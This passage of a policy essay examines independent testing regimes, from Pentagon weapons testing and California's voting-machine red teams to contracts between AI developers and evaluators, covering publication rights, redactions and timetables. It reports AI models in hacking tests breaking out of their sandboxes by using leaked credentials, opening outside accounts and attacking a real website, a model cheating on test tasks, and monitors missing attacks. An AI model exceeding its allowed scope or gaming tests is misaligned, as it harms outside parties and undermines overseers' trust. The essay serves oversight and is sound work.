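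The law protects the office less well against its own department. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), which cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ordered its contractor support to end within a week. The stated aims were to remove redundant functions that the law didn't require and to save more than $300 million a year. The memo also put Carroll Quade, until then the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, in charge of the office.

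*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, shows that the testing office's authorised civilian positions fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June. They rose to 45 by January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126. The number of programmes the testing office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 for the previous four. The cuts don't explain the whole drop, since some programmes had finished testing and others had merged or ended.

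Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to assess, some in fields they didn't know well, and that this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. Quade wrote in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the office had maintained its objectivity and independence. Both accounts may be true, because an independent office can still be too small to read every plan closely. GAO found a higher risk, but no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with an undocumented defect.

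The services may also be able to avoid the office by using a fast track called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on that track, and its staff feared that the services could use it to escape testing requirements.

Congress itself then weakened the director's control over test plans. A law of December 2025, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, created an alternative route for new software, some hardware and any other programme the secretary designates. On this route, the director can't require a particular test plan or insist on approving tests beforehand. The director still has unrestricted access to the raw data and gives an independent evaluation. But losing control over the plan matters, because the director can't learn from the data how a weapon would have done in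 a test that nobody ran. The same law required the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job.

### California's voting machines

California's 2007 review of voting machines moved control of testing from the manufacturers to the state. The machines had already passed federal certification, for which the manufacturers chose and paid the testing laboratories, and the laboratories' reports were confidential. Debra Bowen, who oversaw California's elections as secretary of state, commissioned a "top-to-bottom review" from the University of California. Computer scientists Matt Bishop and David Wagner led it. Some teams attacked the machines, while others read the source code, studied the documentation or checked whether disabled voters could use the equipment.

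The red teams got past the security of all three systems they attacked, which were made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. The reviewers who read Diebold's code found that malicious software on one machine could spread to others across a county. The state published the reports in late July and early August, with confidential annexes for details that would help an attacker. On 3 August, Bowen withdrew approval from the three systems and restored it with new security conditions. She also withdrew approval from a fourth system, which ES&S had supplied too late for the review.

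The vendors complained that the test was unrealistic. The red teams had the source code and weeks of free access in a laboratory, with no poll workers, locks or election-day procedures to stop them. The complaint has some merit. tairc's *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* makes the general point that a successful attack proves a failure was possible under the test's conditions but doesn't show how often it would happen in ordinary use, which the California teams had not tried to estimate. But a corrupt election official may have plenty of time alone with a machine, and source code can leak. Bishop also reported that the red teams had too little time, so their findings were a minimum. Readers could judge the dispute because the state had published the test conditions with the results, which the earlier laboratories had not done.

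### What the sponsor may control

The sponsor should have some control over the test, because an attack on a company's computers may be a crime without permission, and even a permitted attack can damage equipment or expose customers' data. Computer security testers therefore work under rules of engagement, a document written before the test that sets out what they may do. The template that tairc recommends comes from NIST's Special Publication 800-115, a 2008 guide to security testing. It covers the purpose and scope of the test, the people involved, the schedule, the places and systems testers may enter, the techniques they may use, how they must handle data, and whom to call if something goes wrong. The people accountable for the test sign the document.

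For AI, tairc would add the exact version of the model, its safeguards, and the tools it can use. The rules should also specify what would require a halt and who has the authority to order one. They should specify whether a tester who finds something severe may keep exploring it or must preserve the evidence and wait.

Two tests in July 2026, which OpenAI (2026) described on 4 August, showed what can happen when these rules have gaps. In both, outside testers were measuring how well AI models could hack, and models acted outside the simulated networks they were supposed to attack.

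UK AISI had given the models internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The instructions listed which networks the models could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the models could use the internet, which UK AISI considers a possible cause of what followed. It identified 19 events that went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from another developer. GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another model had left in public view, opened accounts with outside companies, and made a computer in the test reachable from the internet. The test began on 25 July. UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August.

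The second tester, a security company called Irregular, had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The made-up name of a target in the exercise happened to match a real website, and a model broke into it, apparently taking it for part of the simulation. Irregular paused its tests, and the owners of the affected systems received a warning.

In both cases the testers, not OpenAI, ran the environment, so their independence from the sponsor did not guarantee containment. OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees on scope with testers, handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and sets expectations for monitoring and stopping a test. A sponsor can reasonably want a say in these matters, since its model may harm people outside the test.

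A sponsor can also use safety restrictions to influence the result. UK AISI had allowed internet access and removed safeguards because the test would otherwise have underestimated the models. A sponsor that refuses both on safety grounds gets a safer test and, quite possibly, a better score. A workable compromise would let the sponsor halt a test or refuse a risky configuration, but require it to give a reason that the testers can publish. The sponsor would have no further authority over the test. Any findings made before a halt would stand, and the sponsor could not rewrite the criteria before testing resumes.

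### A dated plan and a log of changes

If a test plan lists every prompt in advance, the red team can't improvise as good attackers do, and the test becomes a benchmark. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, a practice borrowed from science, but they also say that loosely structured red-teaming remains essential for finding flaws that nobody expected.

The test plan sets the conditions of the test, including the exact version to be tested and the targets that are off limits, but does not specify how the team will try to get in. The parties date the plan and deposit it with someone outside both organisations. If reading the plan would help the sponsor prepare, the third party can keep it sealed until the test is over.

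When the test plan changes, the testers log the change, the date, the reason and who requested it. The Pentagon's testing office has long had a similar rule. The director's annual report to Congress must assess the year's waivers of and deviations from approved test plans, the concerns they raise and what is being done about those concerns, according to the statute in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*.

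Suppose the log of an AI test records two changes to the plan. On the second day, the developer withdrew access to the version without safeguards. On the fourth, a tester noticed something odd and spent the rest of the week on an unplanned attack. Readers need to know about the first change because it weakens a clean report. The second may produce the most valuable finding of the test, and because the log shows that the attack was unplanned, readers can treat the finding as a discovery to confirm in a second test.

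## Who can stop or delay a report

A tester with full control of the test plan may still need the sponsor's permission to publish. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post before publication. Four months later, Anthropic agreed that it would have no right to block METR from publishing findings about the company.

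The publication clause in a testing contract determines who can stop or delay a report. It should cover authorship, review and veto rights, as well as how long publication can be delayed, what happens if a party withdraws, who resolves disputes, and who can see the full text.

### Writing and checking the text

If the contract doesn't give the tester editorial control over the report, the sponsor can write up the test itself, and the tester's findings may reach the public as one paragraph in a product document. For example, readers learned from Anthropic's own system card that Apollo Research had refused to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

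The sponsor should still see a draft, because testers make mistakes and may reveal a secret by accident. METR calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check for that. Early in 2026, it ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies received a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for their approval. METR then made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments. Without such a review, a sponsor would learn of errors only at publication and would probably share less with the next tester.

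A sponsor can also present a judgement as a factual error. Suppose a draft says that a monitoring system missed 12 of 40 attacks and is too weak to rely on. If the sponsor has a log showing that the system missed 11, the tester should correct the number. "Too weak to rely on" is a judgement, which the sponsor can dispute in a published reply. The clause should require the sponsor to identify each sentence it thinks is wrong and supply evidence, and should let the tester decide whether to make the correction.

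Sometimes the sponsor changes the thing under review while the reviewer's report is still in draft. This happened when METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the danger of AI automating research and development. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that covered the changes it expected Anthropic to make. An appendix listed the differences between the two reviews, and METR promised another update if Anthropic's final text materially affected its opinions. Publishing only the updated review would have hidden METR's opinion of the original section.

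### Permission to publish

A sponsor with a right of approval can refuse publication as well as ask for corrections. In the GPT-5.6 Sol case, METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI would review the report only for confidential material and intellectual property. METR says it did not change any conclusions or soften its tone as a result. OpenAI also approved some unflattering findings, including that METR had detected more cheating on test tasks by this model than by any public model it had evaluated in the same setup.

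But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy, so OpenAI never had to decide whether to approve the kind of conclusion a sponsor would most want to block.

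The contract has to say outright that the sponsor has no right to approve the report. If it doesn't mention approval and the parties have signed a non-disclosure agreement, the tester still needs permission to publish anything that draws on confidential material. For testers who work inside a company, that could be nearly everything of interest.

Some contracts don't let the developer block a whole report but do let it block a particular kind of evidence. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an example from November 2026. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception in its models. It will have access to at least one internal-only model but may publish results only about models that OpenAI has released.

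This bar applies to good and bad results alike, so it distorts the published record less than a veto would. But OpenAI decides which models to release, and it may not release a model that tests badly. Companies will sometimes accept more openness. In METR's pilot, all four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR published an assessment of whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission.

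Under Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, also from November, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells one of its researchers only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Apollo's statement of this rule.

If an engineer mentioned over lunch that a monitoring system had been switched off for two weeks, Apollo could look for a gap in the system's logs. If the logs didn't show one, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from published gossip, but readers would learn only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, which could be a false rumour or the most serious finding of the assessment.

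### Delay and withdrawal

An unlimited right to delay a report works much like a veto, because the sponsor may have replaced the system by the time the report appears and can dismiss the findings as out of date. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced the November agreements, lets the company ask its assessors to postpone publication. The company may have a good reason, such as needing time to fix a flaw, and security researchers often allow 90 days for this. The contract should limit the total delay, because a sponsor could otherwise keep requesting short extensions.

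A company's right to withdraw is easier to overlook. In METR's pilot, each company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information in the public report. METR wrote a private report for each company before that approval, so a company could read the findings and withdraw if it disliked them.

Suppose 20 companies join an exercise on these terms, ten have a serious flaw, and the testers find the flaws in seven of those ten. If those seven companies read their private reports and leave, the public report covers 13 companies and lists no serious flaws, although half of the original group had one. METR's report covers four companies, and the terms gave readers no way to find out whether a fifth had joined and left.

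The exit clause that Charnock and colleagues describe is slightly better, because the public at least learns the purpose and dates of the review. Naming the participants at the start is a better solution. Companies could still leave, but the tester would announce when they left and how far the work had got, and could publish whatever it had found by then.

Testers also need the right to leave and to say why. Without it, a tester that can't do the job properly must either publish a weak report or leave without explanation. Either way, the sponsor can still say that an independent organisation examined the system.

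### Disputes and the complete text

Unless the contract provides a way to escalate disputes about access or redactions, they stay with whichever employee manages the project, and that employee can prevail by not answering emails. Transluce would first raise a disagreement with its contact at OpenAI. It could then escalate to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, through which the OpenAI Foundation's board exercises independent oversight. Transluce could also approach the committee directly if these steps failed.

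The same committee will receive Transluce's full findings, presumably including those on internal-only models. This is useful because people with authority over OpenAI will see results that the public won't. If nobody outside the project team gets the full text, nobody can check later whether the redactions were honest.

The committee is part of the sponsor's governance, however independent its members are, and Transluce doesn't mention any duty for the committee to publish. A referee from outside both organisations, whom the parties choose before testing, would be better placed to settle disputes. A regulator could hold a copy of the full text.

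Even if a committee received the full text of a report, the public would have to trust its members. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards on the basis of opaque judgement. Cotra writes that the science of how AI might escape human control is still young, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an evaluator could simply confirm or refute. If Cotra is right, giving a committee the full text can supplement a detailed public report but can't replace it.

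### A timetable from signing to release

The timetable below is one way to combine these clauses. It allows the EU code's 20 working days for the test and counts calendar days from signing.

| Day | What happens | If someone fails to act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The parties sign, announce the test and its release date, name a referee and deposit the test plan with an outsider | Testing can't begin |
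| 14 | The tester receives a working copy of the system and starts | Later dates move back by up to 14 days; after that, the tester may cancel and say why |
| 42 | Testing ends | The tester reports on whatever it completed |
| 56 | The tester sends the sponsor a draft | The tester must still publish a short account of what it did and found by day 91 |
| 70 | The sponsor returns corrections and redaction requests | Silence counts as having no objection |
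| 77 | The tester answers each request and sends disputes to the referee | The sponsor may take unanswered redaction requests to the referee |
| 84 | The referee decides | The disputed passage stays out for now, and the report marks the gap |
| 91 | The tester publishes | The outsider who holds the test plan announces that the report is overdue |
| 121 | Latest release if the sponsor asked for a delay | The tester publishes without further permission |

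Suppose a sponsor learns from the draft on day 56 that the red team broke its safeguard on the second day of testing. Its lawyers might prefer not to reply, and if the contract required the sponsor's approval, they could delay the report indefinitely that way. Under this timetable, a sponsor that hasn't replied by day 70 loses its chance to comment, and the report still appears on day 91.

A sponsor that needs time to fix the flaw must request a delay, which can last at most 30 days, and give a reason. On day 91, the tester publishes a notice that the test took place and that the sponsor asked for a delay, along with the date the report will appear. Two weeks should be enough for the sponsor's review, since one week was enough for four companies in METR's pilot.

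If the referee is slow to rule on a single disputed passage, the default is to publish the rest of the report on time without it. A passage left out by mistake can be added later, but nobody can take back the instructions for an attack once they are public.

The contract should also let the tester publish its main results immediately if the sponsor releases its system, or mentions the test in its advertising, before day 91. Otherwise a company could announce in week seven that outside experts had tested its model, and customers would not learn until week 13 that the experts had broken it.

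### The agreements of 2026

Recent agreements between AI developers and testers differ widely on who can stop or delay a report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. A Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), reports that Anthropic has no veto over publication. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the agreement defines in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

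| Agreement | What the developer can stop, remove or delay | What the tester can publish or do |
|---|---|---|
| METR and OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Must approve the text; can block conclusions that depend on non-public information | Can publish parts that depend only on information now public |
| METR's pilot with four companies, February to March 2026 | Can't block the report; can withhold its own non-public information or leave silently | Writes the report and mentions redactions it considers highly relevant to its conclusions |
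| Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | Has no veto; can require redactions in narrow, preset categories | Can comment publicly on the redactions |
| Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), with OpenAI | Can request redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable; can decline to attest to what employees said | Publishes two reports and can explain redactions, refused attestations and the limits of its work |
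| Goodfire and OpenAI, November 2026 | Can redact confidential information and request delays | Publishes findings as the work proceeds, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR and OpenAI, November 2026 | Can redact confidential information and request delays | Sets its own priorities within one large training run |
| Transluce and OpenAI, November 2026 | Can request redactions; bars results on internal-only models | Has editorial control, can report which access OpenAI refused, and gives its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee |

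OpenAI's terms for METR improved between June and November, when the company replaced its right of approval with rights to redact and delay. Such terms are not universal in the industry. Even at Anthropic, the other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement of Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That may be a good way to improve a model's safety, but it gives outsiders less to rely on than a promised public report.

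Differences like these are hard to spot if every tester describes its contract in its own way. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document its working conditions in its final report. It also plans to state which access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected the conclusions.

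If several testers documented their conditions against the same standard, readers could compare assessments at different companies. But documenting a restriction doesn't remove it. Transluce could clearly describe the bar on internal-only models and still be unable to publish what it learns about them.

### When the sponsor can end the access

Even a tester with a firm right to publish may hesitate to use it if the sponsor can choose not to invite the tester back. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators such as METR and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it at will. METR's staff know that the company can throw them out if they "don't play nice", which a bank can't do to a government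 supervisor.

Gyges considers this the least of the problems and objects mainly to personal ties. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to give up the audit. Gyges also argues that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to keep track of a company that employs thousands.

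METR's account of its own pilot supports part of this criticism. METR says that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected the exercise's design, including the offer of a silent exit. It also set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies.

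METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful author might drop a weakly supported claim about anyone. But the high bar for objecting and the lack of comparisons both made the report less critical of the companies, and readers could hardly have detected either if METR hadn't disclosed them. The lack of comparisons particularly hurts outsiders, because a company that looks worse than its rivals has a strong reason to improve.

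When critics call METR a poor regulator, it usually replies that it doesn't claim to be one. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier statement, says that METR's priority is the science of evaluation and that nobody should consider its work on GPT-4 and Claude an audit. METR also promises, in its conflict-of-interest policy, to disclose any conflict it can't resolve, and it says that donations fund its work. These disclaimers are honest, but they are only a partial answer to Gyges, because Anthropic made the comparison with bank supervision.

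A tester can also avoid the problem by working without the developer. METR lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, of which 12 were partnerships with developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen and had no company involvement, so no sponsor could have stopped them. A tester working alone is free to publish but can't examine unreleased models or a company's internal records.

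Anthropic's October terms came a month after Gyges's essay and address some of it. Six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов, and the company encourages its employees to talk to them. In November, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) recounts that the report raised concern in the field about how close the leading companies were to using AI to build more powerful AI. METR's dependence on access evidently did not stop it from publishing something uncomfortable, but one report can't show what METR would do if it expected to lose that access.

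Critics of OpenAI's programme have focused more on how little access it grants than on whether the company can withdraw that access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but says it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

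OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. These points are reasonable for a first attempt, but a right to publish is of little use if testers can't see enough to reach a conclusion.

A dispute over this broke out within three weeks of the announcement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Mark Chen of OpenAI called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended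 to give. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision during the talks, which were still under way on 5 December.

Apollo's agreement allows it to explain its conditions and limitations in public, a right Apollo considers essential. The right seems to have been useful here, because outsiders learned of the disagreement while OpenAI could still widen the access. Otherwise, they might have learned of the narrow scope only from the final report. But Chen's reaction also shows that speaking up can strain the relationship on which the tester's access depends. Transluce may face similar pressure, since it will write its first report while working out the details of a broader assessment that it and OpenAI intend to begin in early 2027.

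A contract can reduce this pressure by granting access for a fixed term, such as two years, and letting the sponsor end it early only for reasons listed in advance, such as a security breach. A sponsor that ended access early would have to publish the reason, and the tester could publish a final report on the work so far. This would make it difficult to remove a tester quietly after a bad result. The sponsor could still let the contract lapse and hire a more lenient tester, unless a law or an outside body prevented this.

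## What may be removed from a report

A tester with a firm right to publish may still have to leave out the most useful part of its report. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Whether such cuts are acceptable depends largely on the reason for them, which readers usually cannot check.

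### Reasons for withholding

The easiest reason to accept for removing a passage is that it would help attackers. The AAIMES Network, an international network of public bodies that evaluate AI, recommends openness by default in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, its guidance on a Canadian government website. But it warns that a complete account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would give the public an "adversarial playbook". It advises the same caution with hazardous data, such as questions and answers about building weapons. Instead of publishing such a dataset, evaluators can describe how they made and checked it and add some harmless invented examples.

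The guidance also allows evaluators to keep test questions private, since published questions can end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. This does not justify withholding the results. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the evaluator can publish that score and its 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% without revealing any questions.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) rely on both reasons in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They tested eight openly available AI models with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. They published the number of harmful requests (264, across 11 kinds of harm) and the overall share of unsafe answers, which rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack. They withheld the exact prompts, templates, code and settings, but kept the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers to review.

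Personal data is usually the simplest thing to remove. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that one Anthropic researcher told METR that staff now try far more ideas because AI helps carry them out. Readers can use that remark without knowing who made it.

Trade secrets aren't on the AAIMES list, which mostly covers test design. They matter more to sponsors, because a tester with deep access will see training methods and internal figures that a rival would pay for.

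| Reason | What the tester leaves out | What it can still publish | When the reason lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help to attackers | Working prompts, code, hazardous data | That the attack worked, how long it took and how serious it was | After a fix, if there is one |
| Keeping a test reusable | Questions and answers | How the test was built, and the scores with their uncertainty | When evaluators retire the test |
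| Personal data | Names and identifying details | What the person said or did | Seldom |
| Trade secrets | Methods and exact internal figures | Conclusions, and ranges instead of exact figures | When rivals know the secret or it is out of date |

Embarrassment isn't in the table because it is not a good reason to remove anything. It is probably still a common motive, and an embarrassed sponsor will give one of the listed reasons instead.

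### Why a secret and an embarrassment look alike

Suppose a draft report contains the sentence "The monitoring system reads one in five of the agents' actions, and it missed 9 of our 12 attacks." The sampling rate may be a secret, but the nine misses are an embarrassment, so a proper cut would remove the rate and leave the misses. If the sponsor has the whole sentence removed and the gap marked "commercially sensitive", the label is true in the ordinary sense, since news of the misses could drive customers away, but readers don't learn that the system missed the attacks.

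The label explaining a redaction can be imprecise even when nobody is trying to mislead. In early 2026, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, meaning that it would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The public version had five redactions, four of which Anthropic attributed to "intellectual property protection". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that one of those four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR could tell only because it had read the redacted passages. It found the labels appropriate on the whole and did not suggest bad faith.

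Outsiders may be able to judge whether withheld information is really secret by comparing several of a sponsor's reports, since they can't tell from a single report whether the sponsor withholds the same things each time. A company that publishes a figure in good years and calls it secret in bad ones is probably not protecting a secret.

### METR's November report on Anthropic

METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Brinsa writes, METR could talk to Anthropic's researchers and see internal data on training, along with the benchmark results of models that the company had not released. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment. By contrast, the agreement it announced in October, two months after METR had started work, allowed redactions only in narrow, preset categories. METR could disclose whether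 Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase.

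Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the missing material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop AI from speeding up research further. This matters because METR concluded that there were no clear bottlenecks, and readers can't see why.

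METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table and the notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions, though some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept private. METR warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Releasing everything might therefore not have settled the question, but it would have let other people interpret the evidence themselves.

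Anthropic's reason is plausible. Details of how a leading company speeds up its research would be valuable to its rivals, and Anthropic has publicly called for the industry to slow down. It also let METR publish the headline finding, the part most likely to alarm people, which a company acting purely out of embarrassment would presumably have removed first. Still, outsiders can't rule out that some of the missing evidence looks worse than the headline finding. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than it was allowed to make.

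Brinsa points out that METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. METR told readers that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

### The August risk report

A second document shows more clearly what readers can lose. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had access to a private version in which, as Brinsa quotes it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

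Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold, which is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

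The public sentence fits Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false. But it made an uncertain "just under 2" sound like a settled "less than 2", at the one point on the scale where the difference mattered. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative. The omitted uncertainty doesn't seem to be a trade secret, since a rival can't speed up its research by learning that Anthropic is unsure of a number.

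### Judging a redaction

METR had used four criteria to judge the redactions in the Opus 4.6 report:

- Scope: how much is missing, and what kind of material it is.
- Justification: whether the stated reason is the right one.
- Balance: whether the cut weighs the company's legitimate interests reasonably against the public's interest in knowing.
- Materiality: whether the missing passage bears on any substantive disagreement between the reviewer and the company.

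The Opus 4.6 redactions largely met these criteria. There were only five, and the redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions. METR thought that publishing it would have some downside for Anthropic and would tell the public little more about the risk. Some information in one passage, however, could have been published with little downside.

By the same criteria, the November redactions look much more serious, even if Anthropic's reason for them was equally honest. They hid most of the best evidence, which the conclusions depended on. Anthropic was also now cutting METR's document, whereas in the spring METR had reviewed cuts to Anthropic's own.

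The criteria apply to passages marked as removed, but a company can also leave material out without marking the omission. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers a February text in which Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redaction. The text relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as an internal staff survey, and METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

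One experiment in the Opus 4.6 report measured how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. Anthropic told METR in private correspondence that the experiment had methodological flaws and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments. People who read only Anthropic's report had no sign that this information was missing.

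### The limits statement

A limits statement is the tester's public account of what access it didn't get, what material it had to remove, and how this affected its conclusions. For its pilot with four companies in early 2026, METR needed only one sentence, saying that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. In November it had to write almost the opposite about Anthropic. A reader who compares the two statements can tell which report's conclusions can be judged on its evidence and which have to be taken mostly on METR's word.

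For each conclusion, a useful note on removed evidence states what kind of evidence is missing, who asked for its removal and on what grounds, and whether the conclusion would stand without it. The tester also states whether it agrees with the removal. In the invented monitoring example, the tester might write: "At the sponsor's request, we removed the system's sampling rate as a trade secret. Our count of missed attacks doesn't depend on it. We agree with the removal."

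The sponsor shouldn't be able to redact the limits statement. If a description of the cut material would reveal the secret, the tester can make it vaguer, but should always state that something was cut, the ground given for cutting it, and which conclusion the cut affects.

### Different versions for different readers

Many sensitive details are dangerous only if the wrong people see them, so a tester can prepare several versions of a report. The AAIMES guidance distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and independent overseers, and the developer, which may need every detail to fix a flaw.

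The tester should write the full text first, then cut it down. The public summary should keep every conclusion, and a restricted annex should hold the sensitive evidence. The full text should go to a regulator or to a board with authority over the sponsor. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gives only the general outcome of its March test of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and the full report on that test was not made public.

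The parties should name the recipients of each version before the test, because a sponsor that already knows what the full text contains may refuse to share it. After METR's November report, the business and science committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted text and the basis for the redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, gave the same reason as before, that the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

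The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day (Byrne, 2026). He acknowledged the case for keeping commercial secrets out of print, but argued that they could still be shown to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne seems right that White's reason is mainly an argument against publication. A confidential copy could still leak, and the risk grows with the number of people who hold one. Even METR limited who saw the text. Cotra works there but wrote about the report without having seen the unredacted version. The committee would probably also need expert help, since METR's own researchers found the evidence hard to interpret. A protocol could address both problems by letting a few named specialists read the text on the sponsor's premises and report to the committee.

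### A referee for redactions

An independent referee can settle disputes over individual removals, and METR's four criteria would serve well as the referee's instructions. The sponsor identifies the exact words it wants removed and the harm that publishing them would do. The tester states which conclusion depends on those words and proposes a smaller cut if it can. The referee then reads the unredacted passage and chooses the smallest removal that prevents the harm.

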